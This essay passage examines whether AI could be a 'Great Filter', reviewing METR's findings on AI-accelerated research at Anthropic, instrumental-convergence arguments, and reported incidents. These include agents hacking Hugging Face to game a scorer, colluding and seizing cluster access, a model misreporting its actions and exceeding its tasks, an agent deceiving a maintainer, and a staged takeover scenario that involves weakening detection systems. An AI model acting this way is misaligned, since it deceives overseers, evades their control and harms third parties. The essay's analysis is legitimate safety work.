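On 5 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

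METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It very tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to AI. If that is right, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without the extra help from AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people still run the research and use AI mainly as an assistant, but that METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

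The report casts doubt on a judgement Anthropic had made three months earlier. Anthropic treats two years of progress in one year as a threshold it must not reach without stronger safeguards in place, and its August 2026 risk report said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February argument that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, and found that the argument did not adequately support that conclusion.

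Outsiders cannot properly check the new estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that publishing what drives the acceleration could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The estimate also relies on unreleased models, and the blogger thezvi grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at other tasks.

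Even if Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, that does not show that an explosion has begun. While AI is taking over work from people, research labour can grow quickly enough to speed up progress even if λ is smaller than β. Once there is little human work left to take over, the sign of λ − β decides whether progress keeps accelerating. A rate that doubles once and then stays the same would be a big change for Anthropic, but not the explosion Good described.

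Anthropic's staff reported a far larger effect than METR did. In informal polls in October, those who used its best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. Under Cunningham and colleagues' model, a roughly tenfold productivity gain over their 16 points would have been enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. But the newest internal models presumably score well above Claude Opus 4.8, so the 12-fold gain covers more than 16 points. METR considers the polls very weak evidence anyway, because respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

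METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in this finding and changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation. The evidence as a whole makes further acceleration plausible, but gives much less indication of whether it would continue until superintelligence.

### What speed does to the filter claim

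Self-improvement would not kill anyone by itself, and a civilization could come out of an intelligence explosion healthier, richer and better able to reach the stars. The danger is that it makes other threats arrive sooner and leaves less time to deal with them. The 22 authors mention engineered pandemics, attacks on critical infrastructure, AI that escapes human control, and a lead so decisive that it provokes a war or gives one company or state unchecked power.

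The growth equation shows how little time there might be to catch a mistake. Suppose that λ − β is 0.3, the first doubling takes a year, and a thorough safety test takes three months. The test would finish well within the early doublings, but from the eighth doubling on, software would double before the test was finished. The twentieth doubling would take a week. Laws and institutions usually take much longer than three months to change. If λ − β were −0.3, the eighth doubling would take more than four years, enough time to notice a mistake and correct it.

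A fast transition therefore makes it more plausible that AI would ruin nearly every civilization that builds it. It may even affect them all in a similar way, because the difficulty of finding better algorithms depends partly on mathematics, which is the same on every planet. β may therefore not vary much between species. λ probably varies more, since it depends on how a species organizes its research and how many chips it has.

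A species could also choose to develop AI slowly. The 22 authors suggest limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down. Such efforts may well fail on Earth, but for AI to be the filter, they would have to fail almost everywhere, as would the regulation that Garrett proposes.

Faster self-improvement is a problem for the filter claim because it also lets the AI manage without its makers sooner. The AI leaves a silent planet only if it destroys its makers while it still depends on their industry. Suppose an AI could destroy its makers after eight doublings of software and could manage without them after twelve. The period between the two would last about seven months if λ − β is 0.3 and about 30 years if it is −0.3.

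Slow improvement in AI allows more time than fast improvement for a disaster that would leave nothing behind, but it also gives the makers decades to notice the danger and respond. Neither speed fits the Great Filter well, because a filter has to stop almost every civilization and leave almost no AI that expands.

The strongest argument for a silent disaster probably rests on a lopsided transition, in which AI improves quickly at some tasks and lags at others. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration, concentrated in work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Such an AI might be able to disable a power grid long before it could keep one running. Factories also take time to build, however good the software is, so an AI could still depend on its makers' industry for years after an intelligence explosion.

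But a dependent AI that planned ahead would wait. The disaster would therefore have to come from a rash AI, or from people's use of AI, before the AI's other abilities caught up. Cunningham and colleagues think those abilities could catch up quickly, because an AI that is good only at improving algorithms might discover a way to learn everything else.

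## Losing control to misaligned AI

The argument that people will lose control of AI, whether it improves itself quickly or slowly, has four links:

1. Training selects for how an AI behaves, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour.
2. Whatever its goals are, a capable AI benefits from having more resources and from staying switched on.
3. As AI improves, it gains the means to secure both.
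4. By then, people can no longer correct it.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off unless its designers took special care. Bostrom called the general pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that many different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful. He added that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal, so intelligence alone would not make a superintelligence kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone on Earth.

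### Training selects behaviour

Developers train a modern AI rather than writing goals into it. They start with a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, and change the numbers a little at a time so that its answers or actions score better. Because the score depends on what the network does, an AI whose goal is to help people and one whose goal is to score well can behave identically in training and differ only later, when there is a way to score well without helping.

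Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave our ancestors a taste for sweetness because sweet food was rich in energy. We now satisfy that taste with sweeteners that contain almost no energy. They expect a superintelligence's goals to be just as loosely connected to its training.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a real case of training gone wrong. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own) were being tested on their hacking skills when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training had then reinforced them. Unauthorized messages between agents also increased.

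An agent's goals are hard to infer from its behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. A month later, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reached a different conclusion for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after reading the agents' reasoning. The agents already had a way to work out the answers, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could make their cheating look legitimate.

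Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, grants that training will not copy human goals exactly, but asks how close the copy needs to be. People's values also differ, so if an AI's values fell within the human range, a future it controlled might be no worse than one controlled by some other person. Yudkowsky once argued that human values are fragile because leaving out just one, such as the dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet AI-generated faces almost always have noses.

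One weakness of the comparison is that a face generator only has to reproduce faces, whereas an AI might learn exactly what people value and use that knowledge to pass its tests without sharing those values. Grace acknowledges that if training can produce an AI that merely pretends to have the intended goals, its real goals could be almost anything. Her objection therefore works better against mistakes in learning values than against deception. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that existing work already answers her objections or that they disappear in a slightly different version of the argument.

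OpenAI faced a practical form of this problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some internal tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. OpenAI shelved the release and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, will look for the root cause, keep the base model and use training that rewards correct behaviour.

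That training might produce an honest model, or one that misreports its actions only when nobody can check, and either could score well. Still, the tests revealed the problem before the release, and overstepping a task is far less serious than trying to seize power.

### Different goals, similar means

Suppose an AI cares only about finishing a task, and there is a 10 percent chance that its operators will switch it off first. If it can safely disable the switch, its chance of finishing rises from 90 to 100 percent, whatever the task is. This gives it a reason to disable the switch even if it has no fear of death or ill will. But if the attempt has more than a 10 percent chance of failing and getting the AI switched off, it does better to leave the switch alone. The same goals can therefore produce good behaviour in a weak AI and bad behaviour in a strong one, which limits what we can learn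 from testing weak AIs.

Resources create conflict in a similar way. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, the two are probably rivals.

Grace objects that this reasoning applies fully only to an agent that always does whatever best serves a single, consistent set of preferences. No physical system can do that, because the calculations are too hard. Real systems lie somewhere between a thermostat and such an agent. A household robot could follow a huge number of "if X, then Y" rules and tidy the house reliably without ever looking for strange new ways to do it. Grace expects many customers to prefer AIs nearer the thermostat end of the range, because an AI that pursues its goals by unforeseen means is a nuisance even when it's no danger to the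 world.

Some researchers expect AIs to become more consistent by themselves, since inconsistent preferences are wasteful. Grace doubts that this always happens. For example, an AI might prefer apples to bananas, value bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it tries to fix this inconsistency by valuing oranges and pears equally, its preferences are still circular.

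An AI also needs long-term goals for a takeover to be worthwhile. Grace points out that someone who cares most about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to improve their chess.

The July incident was a small-scale example of instrumental convergence. The agents had short tasks, and nobody had trained them to seek power, but OpenAI found that some stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group.

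Self-preservation was much less evident. Cotra recalls in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that several agents volunteered for experiments that ended their own runs early, so that the others could learn something. Others refused to take part in the attack because they considered it unethical. One agent decided it should not harm a real company's systems, then changed its mind when another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. This inconsistency fits Grace's picture better than that of a single-minded maximizer, but it also means an agent with acceptable goals can pick up worse ones from other agents.

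### From unauthorized action to takeover

Wijk and colleagues report that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the company did not grasp the scale of the problem until an alarm went off on 19 July. By the end, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

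This shows that today's AIs can cooperate on a large scale against their operators' wishes, and that a leading developer can fail to notice for weeks. But people regained control. OpenAI stopped the runs, locked away the main model and delayed other training.

The agents' ambitions were also narrow. They put enormous effort into fooling an automatic scorer, including research into altering the records of their own actions. Greenblatt (2026) writes in his summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Much of their effort to fool the scorer was pointless, because OpenAI's version never made the check they were worried about.

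The incident happened under unusual conditions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. It ran with reduced safeguards on a test that included tasks with no known solution. Of the 898 tasks, OpenAI's models had never solved 198, which accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When OpenAI later gave a model ordinary ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, its tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

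The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a different incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but deception was a possible way to complete its task. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior".

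AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the misuse filters. It does not know when the agents understood that their actions were real, or to what extent they believed they were in a fictional test. None tried to break out of the test environment. The runs are good evidence that an AI can turn to deception without being told to, but little evidence about whether one would try to keep power after finishing its task.

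According to later disclosures reported by Engadget, OpenAI's agents also broke into Australia's Medicare system and targeted the websites of two US government departments or agencies. These cases make it harder to dismiss the July incidents as a fluke, although they do not amount to a plan to take power.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new worrying signs of misalignment. As quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, the company called the risk "very low", but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview. It rated the risk for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as "low". These ratings depend on how good the tests are, and they apply to particular models, so they leave open what a superintelligence would do. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* argues that the reassurance about that earlier model sometimes went further than the evidence,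 though it does not claim that the model was unsafe.

Cotra, one of METR's three investigators, is far more worried. In her personal view, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the Hugging Face incident was more than halfway to an AI takeover. She describes how the rest might happen:

1. Agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company.
2. They bring newer and more capable models into it and weaken the systems meant to detect them.
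3. The company hands more and more of its work to these models, until they control how it develops later ones.
4. Governments and armed forces come to depend on the same models, which can then seize power.

She thought in August that the most advanced agents would probably be able to take the first of these steps within six months.

"More than halfway" is a judgement about how ambitious, cooperative and deceptive the agents were, not about how close AI is to running an army or an economy. Cotra's more troubling point is that the agents made little effort to hide from people and could easily have made more. If later agents try harder to hide, there may be no comparable warning.

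Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), doubt that AI would gain so much power before people could correct it. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, while people keep control through audits, monitoring and limits on access. An AI would have to prove reliable in minor roles before anyone trusted it with important ones. This is a reasonable defence against an AI that makes obvious mistakes, but a weaker one against an AI that behaves well until it no longer has to. Ordinary code review stopped the attack in AISI's case, but AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

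Grace also questions whether AI will move suddenly from harmless to overpowering. In *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, an interview with Filan, she notes that chess programs took about 50 years to get from amateur to superhuman play. If AI took decades to cross the range of human ability, people would have many chances to learn from failures. But chess programs did not do research on better chess programs, so self-improving AI might leave people far less time.

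### Would other species lose control too?

Instrumental convergence should hold on every planet, because energy and continued operation help with almost any large project. The difficulty of choosing an AI's goals may be less universal, since it affects species that create AI by rewarding good results. A species that copied its own brains into machines would start with minds that roughly shared its goals. A species that understood intelligence well enough to write it as a program might be able to set the goals directly. Another species might never want more than Grace's rule-following robots.

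Trial and error is still likely to be a common method, because it requires little understanding of how minds work. Species in a hurry might find it first.

On Earth, similar failures have occurred at different companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. But these companies use similar methods and learn from one another, so their failures are closer to one example than to several independent ones.

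AI models differ in how often they take unauthorized actions. AISI's figures imply that such actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and in 1 of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. There were none in the 44 runs with five other models, though some of those models may have behaved better only because they were less capable. Still, if behaviour varies this much within one industry, it would probably vary more between AIs built by species that had never met.

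The requirement of near-certainty is even harder to meet. If each of the four links in the argument had a 99 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain would hold 96 percent of the time. About 4 million of the 100 million civilizations that Garrett's figures imply would still escape.

One reply is that the danger returns with every new AI. But a civilization might also escape for good, for example by building an aligned superintelligence that prevents anyone from building a misaligned one. If *a* is the yearly chance of catastrophe and *b* the yearly chance of reaching lasting safety, the share of civilizations that eventually become safe is

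b / (a + b)

Suppose *a* is 9 percent, about the rate Garrett's timescale requires, and *b* is 0.1 percent. Then 1.1 percent of civilizations reach safety, which is more than a million out of 100 million. To leave just one, *b* would have to be about one in a billion per year. Yudkowsky and Soares could be right about the danger to humanity without the odds being anywhere near that bad for every species.

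### A takeover that comes too early

In Cotra's scenario, people keep supplying the AI with computing power while it gains control, so it could then expand. The planet would go silent only if the AI took over too early and destroyed the industry it still depended on.

A reader of Cotra's post listed possible routes to a takeover. Some of them, such as launching nuclear weapons or releasing a biological agent, might not require the AI to control any factories.

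An AI might refuse to wait because it expected people to shut it down. Suppose it needs five more years before it can run industry alone, and each year there is a chance *r* that its makers disable or replace it. Its chance of lasting that long is

(1 − r)⁵

If a takeover after five years would certainly succeed, and the AI cares only about surviving in the long run, striking now is the better gamble only if the AI is more likely to outlive its makers by striking than to last the five years. The last column shows how many AIs would survive if 100 million of them correctly judged an early strike worthwhile.

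| Yearly chance of shutdown | Chance of lasting five years | AIs that survive an early strike |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | more than 95 million |
| 10% | 59% | more than 59 million |
| 50% | 3.1% | more than 3 million |
| 90% | 0.001% | more than 1,000 |

Every row leaves too many survivors. To reduce the number to about one, the yearly chance of shutdown would have to be about 97.5 percent everywhere. Rival AIs could make waiting more dangerous, since each might fear that another would strike first. But one rival might also be ready to run industry when the others were not.

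A silent disaster is therefore more likely to come from AIs that badly misjudge their chances or don't care what happens to themselves. The agents at OpenAI give some reason to take this possibility seriously. In early July, before the attack on Hugging Face, their heavy activity brought down the internal software service they were using to communicate. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped out their messages. Later, some agents seem to have crashed their own virtual computers while testing new techniques. An AI that was equally careless with a planet's power stations could destroy both itself and its makers.

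For this to be the Great Filter, though, nearly every AI that destroyed its makers would have to be both that careless and able to overpower a civilization.

An AI with only short-term goals would have no reason to keep itself running after achieving them. But it would also have little reason to take over a planet, which is Grace's point about the chess player. It could still do great damage while pursuing something smaller, for example by disabling a power grid to get past an obstacle. That would more likely cause civilizational collapse than extinction, and the survivors might rebuild.

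## Autonomous weapons, nuclear escalation and engineered pandemics

A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end both a civilization and its AI, so either would explain why we see no sign of other civilizations more easily than a takeover by a superintelligence, which would leave the AI in place. But a Great Filter must also stop nearly every civilization permanently, which is harder for a war or a pandemic to do.

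AI could make such disasters more likely by letting weapons choose their own targets, leaving leaders less time to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and helping more people make biological weapons.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

Once a person switches on an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. Because it matches what its sensors detect against a stored description of a target, the operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous if a person makes the targeting decisions, and some autonomous weapons use no AI. Outsiders often cannot tell how much control a human had over a particular attack. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* mentions concern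 about weapons with autonomous functions in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

Autonomous weapons alone are a poor candidate for the filter because they need factories, fuel and ammunition, and killing a whole species would take an enormous number of them. The larger danger is the runaway escalation that Garrett fears, which could begin if one country's machines misidentified a target and another country's machines responded within seconds.

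Diplomats have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, met in Geneva for its seventh review conference. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of the year. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations, and nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

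After an all-night session, the conference agreed to spend two years developing an instrument but left open whether the instrument would be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and limits on the rest.

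Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would leave much of the danger in place. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons does not cover nuclear weapons, so a protocol under it would probably not govern the use of AI in nuclear command.

### Less time to decide

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These pledges cover the final decision, but AI could still influence which radar signals look like missiles, how leaders interpret an enemy's intentions and which options their advisers give them.

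In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) cites James Johnson's argument that AI could destabilize deterrence by speeding up decisions and by reasoning in ways people cannot follow. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) adds that people might come to rely on an AI adviser so heavily that they approve its proposals with little thought. The AI would then effectively be in charge, even though a human still gave the order.

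Time to decide matters because people have caught dangerous mistakes before. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) credits two Soviet officers, Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, each with preventing a full-scale nuclear exchange.

Suppose a warning system produces one convincing false alarm every ten years. If officers have time to recognize 99 percent of false alarms, a mistaken launch happens about once in 1,000 years. If a faster system leaves them time to recognize only 90 percent, the rate rises to about once in 100 years. AI could also make false alarms rarer, so it could raise or lower the overall risk. A government that used better sensors to give its officers more time would be safer than one that used them to respond faster.

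### War games played by language models

Several experiments have put language models in charge of simulated countries, some imaginary and some real. Rivera and colleagues simulated eight nations, all run by the same model, for 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn, each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Each simulation started from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, showed sudden escalation that was hard to predict, and most escalated even from a peaceful start. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

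Those models are long out of date, but newer ones are not clearly more peaceful. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike.

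All-out nuclear war was much rarer. It happened three times, and a model chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning or a limited nuclear campaign, and a random accident built into the game turned that choice into all-out war. No model made a concession, though the options ranged from a minor one to complete surrender.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole difference. Still, a test without time pressure could make a model look much safer than it would be in a crisis.

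In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues found much lower rates of nuclear use. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Jensen's group varied the country and the wording to turn these into 9,514 questions, and put each to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. They chose nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model.

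The two results are less contradictory than they look, because a low rate per decision can add up to a high rate over a whole crisis. Games in Payne's tournament averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. The highest rate of nuclear use that Jensen's group found was 1.9 percent per decision. If decisions were independent, that rate would lead to nuclear use in about 45 percent of such games. The remaining gap is probably because each side in the game responds to the other's escalation.

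The models' advice was also inconsistent. A model's five attempts all agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent they included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices. On average, the models recommended nuclear threats or use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

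It is harder to defend a model's recommendation changing with the language it reasons in. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which only one of two fictional countries has nuclear weapons. Nine models each chose the nuclear-armed country's move in the final round, after nine scripted rounds of rising tension. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

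These experiments do not estimate the chance of nuclear war. Neither Payne's games nor Jensen's questions included a human comparison group, and no model controlled a real weapon. But the experiments are good evidence against giving today's models authority over nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that nobody can yet verify whether a model's military decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation, so two governments could sign an arms control agreement and still be unable to check each other's AI.

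### Help for would-be bioterrorists

Nuclear weapons need fissile material, which a few governments control fairly well. A pathogen spreads by itself, so an attacker would need much less industrial capacity, and the main obstacle might be skill. AI could lower that obstacle by teaching beginners or by helping experts design new pathogens.

Governments cannot simply ban the relevant knowledge, because medicine needs it too. Nielsen argues that any sufficiently deep understanding of biology can be used for both good and harm. He also doubts that safeguards inside AI models will last. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that removing the safeguards from one openly available language model cost only a few hundred dollars.

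The best evidence on beginners comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks that represented the skills needed to make a virus. They were trained only in safety and, before being assigned to groups, in how to use AI. The AI companies' biological safety filters were off.

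Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. People with AI tended to get further through the individual steps. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

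This result is reassuring about beginners using the models of mid-2025. We can infer little from it about newer models and even less about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills that the participants lacked. The study also measured success at laboratory tasks, which requires far less than making a weapon that could end a civilization.

### How many people could end a civilization?

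The physician John Sotos combines the number of dangerous actors and their behaviour in one equation in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. Let E be the number of people, groups or states that could each end their civilization, and P the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that the civilization is still communicating after y years is

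C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

The time by which half of all civilizations have fallen silent is the value of y that makes C(y) one half. When P is small, it is approximately

median lifetime = ln 2 / (E × P)

In Sotos's example, a million actors each have a one-in-a-billion chance per year of destroying their civilization. This makes the annual risk about 1 in 1,000 and the median lifetime of a civilization about 700 years. His 56,000 years span 80 of those lifetimes, so the number of surviving civilizations halves 80 times, leaving one in 2⁸⁰, or roughly one in 10²⁴.

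The last column below applies his equation to the 100 million civilizations that Garrett's figures imply.

| Actors (E) | Yearly chance for each (P) | Median lifetime | Time until one in 100 million is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 3,000 | 1,000 years | 28,000 years |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 700 years | 18,000 years |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 700 years | 18,000 years |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 7 years | 180 years |

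Sotos estimates that E, the number of actors able to end civilization, is about two for nuclear weapons, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. Faster warning systems and autonomous weapons would mainly raise P, the probability per year that each such leader does so. Biotechnology could raise E instead. As a rough guide to how large E could become, Sotos counted about 180,000 people who had each published at least five papers involving genetic techniques in eight years, though he grants that far fewer can engineer organisms.

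AI might raise E by giving more people the necessary skills. If E rose 1.4-fold, as Hong and colleagues estimated for their laboratory tasks, a median lifetime of 700 years would fall to about 490. At the top of their range, it would fall to about 260. These changes would matter a great deal to the people alive at the time, but would hardly change the argument about the filter. Garrett's timescale of 200 years would require E × P to increase about a hundredfold, as in the last row.

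AI systems that could end a civilization would also count towards E, and software is easy to copy. But a million copies of one model would not be a million independent actors, because they might all refuse the same request or all fail in the same way. Sotos adds that malicious software could destroy a civilization of networked machines, perhaps more easily than disease destroys living things, because designed programs are probably less diverse than organisms. This is one of the few ways a machine civilization might also go silent.

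### Why the risk would not stay constant

The equation assumes that E and P are constant. Sotos accepts that both would change in reality, and shows that growth in E shortens the median lifetime. If E grew by 2 percent a year, a median lifetime of 700 years would fall to about 135.

But the risk could also fall. E depends on the balance between attack and defence, so a good defence reduces the number of actors who can succeed. If the total risk starts at 1 in 1,000 per year and declines by 1 percent each year, the yearly risks sum to only 0.1 over all future years, and about 90 percent of civilizations survive indefinitely.

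Sotos gives several reasons to doubt that defences would keep up. There may be many possible attacks, each needing its own remedy, and a remedy has to reach almost everyone before the disease does. Leaders also have to act in time. Nielsen is more hopeful and compares biological safety to fire safety. People prevent fires with safer building materials, alarms and building codes rather than by trying to make matches harmless, and by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. AI could help build similar protections against biological threats, for example by detecting outbreaks sooner.

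Civilizations would also differ in their risk, which matters even more for the filter. If just one civilization in a million had a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, 100 of Garrett's 100 million civilizations would belong to this safer group, and 57 of them would still be communicating after 56,000 years. If all civilizations faced the same risk, as Sotos assumes, the expected number of survivors would be practically zero. The many halvings that produce his enormous filter therefore don't occur if even a few civilizations are much more careful than the rest.

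Actors' decisions are probably not independent either. In a world war, many people simultaneously become more willing to use terrible weapons. After a near miss, governments may tighten control over all these weapons. The equation leaves out near misses and treats every attack as successful.

### A vulnerable world

Under Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, careful civilizations might also fail. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. In his 2019 paper, he argues that if such technologies exist and invention continues, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world gets much better at preventing individuals and governments from using them.

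Nielsen calls the worst cases "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, cheap technologies that would end humanity. He prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, because that changes with its technology and institutions. In 1960, threatening humanity's existence took a sizeable share of the world's resources, but smaller groups can now use bioengineering to cause world-changing destruction. He worries that superintelligence could discover such dangers ten or a hundred times faster than people have, while laws and defences still change slowly.

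Experts can badly misjudge what a technology will do. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. In 1946, physicists had concluded that a thermonuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. They were right, but if the laws of physics had allowed it, every species that tried such a bomb might have died in the same way.

A black ball of this kind would be an unusually good filter because the laws of physics, which are the same everywhere, would provide the common cause that separate accidents lack. It could also kill without malice. But a technology that easy to discover would eventually ruin civilizations that had no AI, so AI would only make the disaster happen sooner. AI would be essential to the filter only if, without it, civilizations would have had time to build defences or settle other planets.

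The danger from biological weapons is less universal than a physical law, because a virus that kills one species may be harmless to another. Sotos argues, however, that any species produced by evolution must pass on hereditary information, will suffer from errors in it and will want to correct them. The medicine developed to do this could be turned into a weapon. That makes dangerous biotechnology plausible on many planets, though not equally easy to use on all of them.

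Bostrom's hypothesis also requires less destruction than a Great Filter would. He counts the death of 15 percent of the world's population as devastation. That would be the worst disaster in recorded history, but almost seven billion people would survive.

### Would anyone survive?

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the American policy research organization RAND, examines whether AI could cause human extinction, and not only a catastrophe, through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate damage to the climate. The researchers could not show that AI would definitely be able to kill everyone by any of these means, but they could not rule it out.

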